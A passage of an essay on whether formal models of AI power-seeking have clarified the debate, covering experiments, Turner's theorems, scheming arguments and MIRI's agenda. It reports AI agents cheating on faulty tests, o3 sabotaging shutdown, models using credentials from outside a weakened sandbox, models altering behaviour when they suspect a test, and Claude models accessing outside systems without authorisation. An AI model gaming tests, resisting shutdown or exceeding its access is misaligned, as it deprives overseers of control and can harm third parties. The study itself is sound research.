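The agents' weights stayed fixed, so any change in their behavior came from the text they had read. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the new problem's record was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% cheated on the new problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39%, not far above 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The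 agents seem to be responding to recent history, like the network that learns which lever gives rewards, rather than pursuing a lasting goal.

Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

### Shutdown and the missing ranking

The coffee model and Thornley's theorems in *The shutdown problem* both predict that some agents will resist shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported similar behaviour in language models. It asked models to solve a series of maths problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, they received a message that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to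 allow the shutdown.

Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team then built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem. Trying to save its answers first counted as a failure, so the failures below include much more than sabotage. Each row covers 1,000 runs.

| What the model was told, and when shutdown came | Complied at once |
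|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention shutdown; it comes mid-task | 7% |
| Told that it may get a shutdown message and must comply; mid-task | 84% |
| Told that complying takes precedence over every other instruction; mid-task | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it and it will be wiped | 100% |
| No added ranking; shutdown comes after it has handed in its answers | 100% |

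The researchers concluded that the instructions had been ambiguous. The same user had told the model both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, with no indication of which mattered more.

We can write this down with the terms of the coffee model. Let *g* be what the model gains by finishing its task, *c* the weight it gives to the order to accept shutdown, and *s* any value it places on staying on for its own sake. It resists if

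$$g+s>c$$

In the first row, the task comes with no order to accept shutdown, so *c* is small. The order in the second row makes *c* larger, but not necessarily larger than *g*. The wording in the third row makes *c* exceed *g*, and resistance disappears. In the last row, the task is finished, so *g* is zero and only *s* could lead the model to resist. The row about replacement is where *s* should matter most. A strong survival drive should have produced resistance in these two rows, but none appeared. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate for that exact set-up is probably below about 0.3%.

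The precise wording worked as a specification because it supplied the missing comparison, ranking obedience absolutely above finishing the task. That ranking holds at any stakes, whereas LeCun's fixed penalty deters the coffee robot only when little is at stake. No ordinary expected-utility maximiser has such a ranking, because the ranking violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity condition, since even a small risk of disobeying would outweigh any chance of finishing the task.

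The same clarified wording also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. But Palisade still found some resistance with its own clarified instructions, and the Google DeepMind researchers confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than theirs. Two instructions that seem to express the same ranking therefore produced different behaviour, so a sentence in a prompt doesn't specify a ranking as exactly as a term in an equation does. A critic also thought that the earlier order to comply had been clear enough, which would make the 16% failure rate in the second row harder to excuse. The experiment shows that a precise instruction can work in this setting, but the researchers didn't claim that theirs would work everywhere.

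The result is evidence against a survival drive but not against the coffee argument, which does not depend on one. Russell's robot resists shutdown because it can't finish its task while it is off, and the same concern appears in Gemini's written reasoning. A member of Palisade's team agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. Shutdown is only one of many things that could get in the way of a task, and it is still unclear whether developers can state in words every limit they want a model to observe.

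The test doesn't distinguish pursuing reward from pursuing the task, because the model got no reward for either choice. In its written reasoning, the model also often doubted that the situation was real. It considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of the runs where it didn't comply in the first version, and in 89% of the smaller number of runs where it didn't comply after a warning.

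### Using what nobody handed over

According to the power-seeking arguments, extra resources help with most tasks, so a capable agent has a reason to take them. Anthropic tests for a small version of this behavior by running its models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to limit which files and systems a program can reach. It deliberately weakened the sandbox, then counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the following rates.

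| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

If the outside files helped with the task and using them had no drawback for the model, an optimal agent pursuing only the task would have used them every time. None of the three models came close to that. Mythos 5 used them about 12 times as often as Mythos 5.2, a later model in the same series that is better at finding software flaws, so greater ability doesn't explain the difference.

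In the coffee model, two robots with the same opportunity behave differently if they have different penalties. Similarly, the simplest explanation of the sandbox results is that the files were about equally useful to each model, but training had made the models differ in how much weight they gave to staying inside the sandbox. An argument from optimality identifies the incentive and its direction, but how often a model acts on it depends on quantities the argument leaves open. Here those quantities changed a great deal between versions, whereas a forecast based on the incentive alone would have been the same for all three models.

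These rates also come from scenarios that Anthropic designed to tempt the models, so they aren't rates for ordinary use. For Mythos 5.1, the version in between, Anthropic reported unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. It judged that these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any independent goal. This is what we would expect from the coffee argument, and it gives no sign that the model was pursuing reward. But the figure includes only actions that the monitoring detected, and an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it.

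### Models that suspect a test

Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic acknowledges this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

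In a formal agent, this suspicion would be a belief about the environment, and it would have the same effect as the parcel machine's belief about its operator. Suppose a model never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test, and leaves at a fixed rate otherwise. If it suspects a test in half of the scenarios, an observed rate of 3.1% means a rate of 6.2% when it has no suspicion. If it suspects a test in 90% of them, that rate is 31%. Suspicion alone could explain the whole fall from 39% to 3.1% only if it stopped the model in about 92% of the cases where it would otherwise have left the sandbox. That seems like a lot, but the observed rate can't rule it out. A model's stated doubts don't show how much suspicion contributed either, since it may suspect a test without mentioning it, or mention it and act no differently.

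Believing that nothing is real can also make a model less careful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models, during tests of their hacking ability, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, it found the same four and no others as severe. An agent that believed its instructions would have had no reason to think anyone could be harmed, so these cases reveal little about what the models would do to systems they knew were real.

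## Have formal models changed how researchers disagree?

When LeCun, Russell and others argued about the coffee robot in September 2019, Alexander Turner was already trying to prove that agents with many different goals would seek power. He wasn't ready in time, and later wished he could have sent them a paper. He wrote that the debate "suffers for lack of formal grounding" and that he didn't think people had significantly changed their minds. In his view, they should have agreed on a task environment and the objectives an agent might have. They could then have debated the probability that seeking power is optimal, or that an agent would learn to do it.

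Turner soon proved theorems about when seeking power is optimal. His own recorded changes of mind are the best evidence of how those theorems affected the argument.

### How Turner's claims shrank

In December 2019 Turner, writing as TurnTrout, announced his results in a post whose title included the words "Provably Instrumentally Convergent". He claimed, with no exceptions, that optimal policies tend to seek power. Two other alignment researchers, Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, noticed that he had misinterpreted one of his results. Turner published an explanation of the problem and later rewrote much of the post.

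The revised version, Turner's *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019), includes a counterexample in which one route leads to a state with no further choices and another leads to a state with one more choice. For a certain distribution of rewards and discount rate, the first route is optimal about 91% of the time. Shah and Kosoy could catch the mistake because Turner had defined his terms. In the informal version of the thesis, "tend to" has no exact meaning, so it would be hard to show that anyone had used it wrongly.

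John Wentworth praised Turner's definition of power in a review but argued that an MDP is a poor model for the subject. An MDP treats the whole world as a single state, which makes it hard to represent resources, rivals who compete for them, or an agent that controls only some things. Wentworth proposed a model with many connected variables. In a strategy game, for example, players can create or destroy almost any unit given enough time and resources. Only a few resource counts matter in the long run, so anyone who wants to influence the distant future has to compete for those resources. Turner replied that Wentworth was right.

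Other readers accepted the mathematics but disagreed about what it meant. One said Turner could have presented the same theorems as good news, because optimal agents that tend to keep their options open should also tend to avoid irreversible changes, which sounds like a safety feature. This reader suspected that two people with opposite views on alignment would draw very different conclusions from the theorems if they saw them without commentary. Turner replied that in a branching tree, every agent eventually reaches a final state and has no options left. The reader answered that a tree makes this unavoidable, and that if exactly one branch allowed the agent to turn back, that branch would probably be the most popular.

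The optimistic reading is incomplete because the theorems are about the agent's own options. An agent could preserve all of its options while taking away everyone else's, for instance by disabling the person who can switch it off. But Turner acknowledged that his theorems don't show that an agent would do this either.

Formality also made the idea harder to follow for one reader, who considered instrumental convergence very simple but still couldn't understand the paper after hours of reading. Turner tried to improve the vocabulary after a colleague asked him what was converging, since a model of optimal policies contains no process that converges on anything. He renamed the idea "robust instrumentality", but the name didn't catch on and he went back to the old one.

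### Why he gave up on the theorems

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the power-seeking paper in 2021. Within a year, Turner wished he had stopped working on the subject sooner. His *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022) begins with the "profound mistakes" he thought he had made as a student. When a colleague questioned his regret about the power-seeking work, he replied that he couldn't imagine anyone ever saying that alignment might have gone unsolved without it. The colleague disagreed, and said they had often sent researchers at DeepMind to the paper. For specialists in reinforcement learning, a formal conference paper was a much better reference than Omohundro's essay. This is some evidence that the theorems led researchers to consider the argument, but it doesn't show that they changed anyone's conclusion.

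Turner's judgements became harsher. In May 2023 he added a note to his 2019 post, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" on proving such theorems. Later that year he said he was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis, but sometimes fantasised about retracting the first paper so that it would stop misleading people.

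Turner had changed his mind about how reward affects a trained network, although nobody had found a new mistake in the proofs. His theorems describe the best policy for a given reward function, and he had assumed that this was a guide to what a network trained on that reward would do. In early 2022 he and Quintin Pope came to believe that the assumption was wrong, for the reasons he gave in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Checking the proofs more carefully wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the assumption was about how the model applied to real systems.

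Turner's new view also rested partly on mathematics. He cites the equations of PPO, a common training algorithm, in which reward controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. So he replaced a formal description of an ideal agent with one closer to the code developers run. He still valued precision, and later regretted not setting out his new theory as a neat list of propositions, because a list would have been easier to criticise and would have made his own errors easier to spot.

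He also added a warning to his review of the 2019 debate, calling the idea that reward functions specify goals a misconception. The review had mentioned only in brackets the probability that an agent *learns* to seek power. By his later standards, the participants should have been debating that question. He was less critical of his second paper, written with Tadepalli, which doesn't assume optimal policies and which he thought had a chance of applying to realistic training.

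### Counting the wrong things

*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* also criticises a related argument about scheming, where a model behaves well during training to protect a hidden plan. Joe Carlsmith had argued that a schemer could earn high reward with almost any long-term goal, while a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific one. On this argument, we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

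Turner quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who use the same reasoning to reach a conclusion known to be false. Suppose a network has learned some sums, and we test it on ten new ones with 100 possible answers each. There are 100¹⁰ ways to fill in the answers, and only about one in 40 million of them gets at least half the sums right, so by counting we would expect the network to fail. Belrose and Pope describe a real experiment with four-digit addition, where the odds by this method were far worse. The trained networks still did well on new sums, so training doesn't select at random from all the functions that fit the data.

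The power-seeking theorems rely on a similar count of shuffled reward functions. Turner called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers on them.

Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, agreed that counting functions like this is invalid, but said his own arguments had always been about settings of a network's weights, or about the simplicity weighting that AIXI uses. The difference matters because many settings can produce the same function. Suppose one honest function has 1,000 settings that produce it, while each of 100 scheming functions has only one. Counting functions favours scheming by 100 to 1, but counting settings favours honesty by 10 to 1. Turner replied that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to do such a count, and said Hubinger agreed. Neither had changed his mind about scheming,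 but they had settled one point and could say what they would need to know to settle the next.

The addition example refutes a way of arguing, but it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Turner accepts this, and he limited his claim to models trained on text and then lightly adjusted with human feedback. When a reader asked about AIs trained for a very long time on the results of their actions, until they learn to pursue outcomes in general, Turner agreed that this could be "a very bad idea", because training for agency may well produce it. The o3 reinforcement learning run that Højmark and colleagues studied is closer to the reader's case than to Turner's.

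Turner still thought AIs might seek power. His *Intrinsic power seeking* considers an AI that wants power for its own sake because training has directly strengthened that desire. The theorems can't represent this possibility well, since they treat power only as a means to something else. But he had become more optimistic overall. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that without the counting argument, the probability of scheming "plummets substantially". He still worried, among other dangers, about states misusing AI and people instructing AI agents to carry out large-scale projects.

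Thorstad reached a similar conclusion about counting without relying on Turner's view of reward. He thinks the argument for catastrophe requires that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem about shutdown most naturally supports a different claim, that an agent whose goals would be disastrous for humanity is likely to resist being switched off.

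In 2019 Zador said that killing the human was an unnatural solution, and the argument got little further. Thorstad was responding to a theorem, so he could accept the proof and identify the premise he thought was missing. He concludes that nobody can derive the danger from almost no assumptions about the agent, and that the case for it should include assumptions about how the system learns and what it trains on. Turner also came to think his theorems lacked these assumptions.

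### A theory of agents from first principles

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a much larger theoretical project in its technical agenda, which was to find out how to design an agent that reasons well and reliably pursues its objectives, even in situations its programmers never imagined. It called this problem "highly reliable agent design". *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes it as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

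MIRI studied how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. It also studied logical uncertainty, which concerns facts that follow from what the agent knows but would take too long to work out, such as the trillionth digit of π. Two other topics were how an agent should make decisions when others can predict or copy it, and how it could trust a successor too powerful for it to simulate. Ideally, the answers would combine into a complete description of an agent, like a version of AIXI that is part of the world it reasons about.

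Supporters had at least two hopes for this work. The modest one was that researchers would become less confused about reasoning and agency, and so get better at predicting and fixing problems in systems that other people build. That requires good concepts but no exact equation for what the AI does. The ambitious hope was for a theory precise enough to build an agent from. Such an agent would do more of its thinking in the part its designers understand than AlphaGo did, whose programmers understood the search and the training procedure but not the reasoning inside the trained network. An objection to one of these hopes may not apply to the other, so critics and defenders could easily argue about different claims without noticing.

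In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who had proposed the value learner in 2011, published a critique of the programme. By then he led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that had funded MIRI. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for the research, but ended up with a simple argument that without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason, we will probably make many mistakes in designing it, and even small mistakes could be catastrophic.

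Dewey agreed that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes could cause a catastrophe, but he doubted that better theories of this kind would apply to the first advanced AI systems. He knew of no case of anyone using a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real system, and he considered AIXI a strong example of such a theory going unused.

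He gave the theory roughly a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it became mature and little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other research, which he expected to make the theory unnecessary in about half the cases where it would otherwise have helped. The main alternative he had in mind was training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

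Dewey also saw the programme's limited support among AI researchers as evidence against it. His organisation had asked seven professors and a graduate student to review some of MIRI's papers, and the reviews weren't encouraging. Dewey's own treatment of a similar case shows that this evidence is weaker than it looks. He believed MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He had reasons for treating the two cases differently, including the opinions of technical advisers he trusted, but those reasons depend on whose judgement one trusts.

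Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, replied that AIXI was a poor test because it mostly combined ideas the field already used, so it added little once people knew the parts. He thought the work of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes was a better example of useful basic theory. He also compared the mistakes he feared to a small decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of text, which was still causing security flaws decades later.

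Dewey asked which failures the research would prevent. According to a reply in the discussion, particular open problems usually aren't linked in a simple way to particular failures, and MIRI expected a better general understanding to help with many failures at once. That may be true of most basic science, but it left outsiders with little to check.

Dewey said that attempts to apply complete descriptions of this kind to existing AI systems could change his mind. Uesato and colleagues' 2020 work on decoupled approval is at least a step in that direction, since they proved a result about a training rule and then found little tampering when they used it. But their theorem is about how a network updates and doesn't require a general theory of ideal reasoning.

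The programme's prospects also depended on how much time was left. A commenter on *What just happened*, a retrospective on the alignment field, recalls Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known thinker, saying in an interview that he did his "crying in 2015". The commenter takes this to mean that he had concluded superintelligence would arrive before anyone solved alignment. If that reading is right, he lost hope because time was short, a problem that no theorem about agents could address.

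### Does the reward maximiser crowd out other designs?

Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, makes a different complaint. He accepts that it is useful to think of intelligence as reward maximisation, but believes doing so is having "an overly narrowing effect on the debate". People who discuss only reward maximisers find many ways for AI to go wrong, and may then struggle to move on to what they could ask designers to build.

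As an example of something they could ask for, Holtman describes an AI that chooses advertisements for a company. The AI lists every advertisement it could show. A separate program then removes the illegal ones, such as gambling advertisements aimed at children, and the AI picks the most profitable of the rest. If a gambling advertisement would earn 5, a video game 3 and a book 2, a pure reward maximiser shows a child the gambling advertisement, and Holtman's design shows the video game. It would do the same if the gambling advertisement earned 5,000, because the filter removes illegal advertisements regardless of profit. LeCun's fixed penalty for the coffee robot, by contrast, stops working when the stakes are high enough.

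The filter could be an expert system, a 1980s technology in which people write the rules by hand. Holtman predicts that a machine-learning researcher would instead propose a neural network that reads the law and works out the rules. He attributes this preference to fashion, since few programmers want to translate statutes into code. Nobody yet knows how to make a neural network do this reliably, so the discussion may end with everyone agreeing that law-abiding AI has to wait for more research.

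Holtman objects to one kind of agent and specifies another in response. His diagrams show what information the AI uses and in what order it makes its choice, so a critic can examine them as closely as the specification of AIXI. One weakness is that, after filtering, the AI still looks for the most profitable action left, which could be a harmful one that no law mentions. The design also needs an explicit list of actions that a program can check, which is easier to supply for advertisements than for an agent that writes its own code.

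He also suggests that a regulator could require an AI to plan with a world model that is wrong in a specific way. The ignorant agent on the diamond grid does something similar when it plans as if nobody will change its reward function. The literature on reward maximisers therefore already included at least one design of the kind he wanted. This suggests that the frame restricts theorists less than it restricts the policy discussions he was mainly addressing.

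### Theory first or experiments first

Many of these disputes depend on whether intelligence is simple enough to have a good general theory. In the discussion of *What just happened*, one commenter argues that intelligence is probably too complicated, so every theory will need absurd simplifications, and that studying human intelligence would be more useful. Someone replies by asking whether the commenter would have said the same about physics before Newton or life before Darwin. Another commenter adds that only a few people have seriously tried to find such a theory, compared with the enormous effort put into deep learning.

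The examples of Newton and Darwin show that a subject can look hopelessly messy until someone finds the right theory, but not how often this happens, because they come from fields where someone did find one. An early contributor to MIRI's kind of theory was more modest in the same discussion. His work had supplied the main result of a paper on cooperation between programs, but he didn't think the field had much connection to the AIs people are developing now, and called it "only" an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy.

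Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is also sceptical. He has written that more than a decade of dealing with messy AI systems made him doubt "this overly theoretical mode of thinking". He objects in particular to the hidden assumption that an AI will pursue a single, coherent, narrow goal. One critic replied that seeking power is in fact optimal, and that this helps to explain markets, biology and computer security. They may both be right, because a theory can describe which strategies win a competition without describing any particular network's goals. Amodei has in mind systems like Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, whose parts had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

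Thorstad argued against the theorems mostly without experiments, but he also ran a small test. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available, whether it would do this if it were superintelligent and had that goal. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that a model can understand what people mean by such an instruction, but a chatbot's answer to an ethical question is a poor guide to what it would do while carrying out a long task.

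Some strategic disagreements involve terms that nobody has defined well. The sequel to *What just happened* argues that the aim of advancing alignment research faster than AI capabilities is hard to tell apart from other aims, such as buying time for later work, and that this vagueness leaves room for deception. It also blames the alignment community's fear of criticising powerful people, which a clearer definition wouldn't remove.

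Turner moved to experiments at the end of 2022 because he was tired of arguing online. Andrew Critch, the colleague who had questioned the word "convergence", had advised him to do something other people didn't know how to do and let them ask how he did it. Turner's team then studied a network that had learned to guide a mouse through a maze to some cheese. They found a pattern in its internal activity connected with the cheese, and when they subtracted it, the mouse headed away from the cheese. Turner had predicted that the network would have several goals, each active in different situations, and he reported that his team had looked for them and found them.
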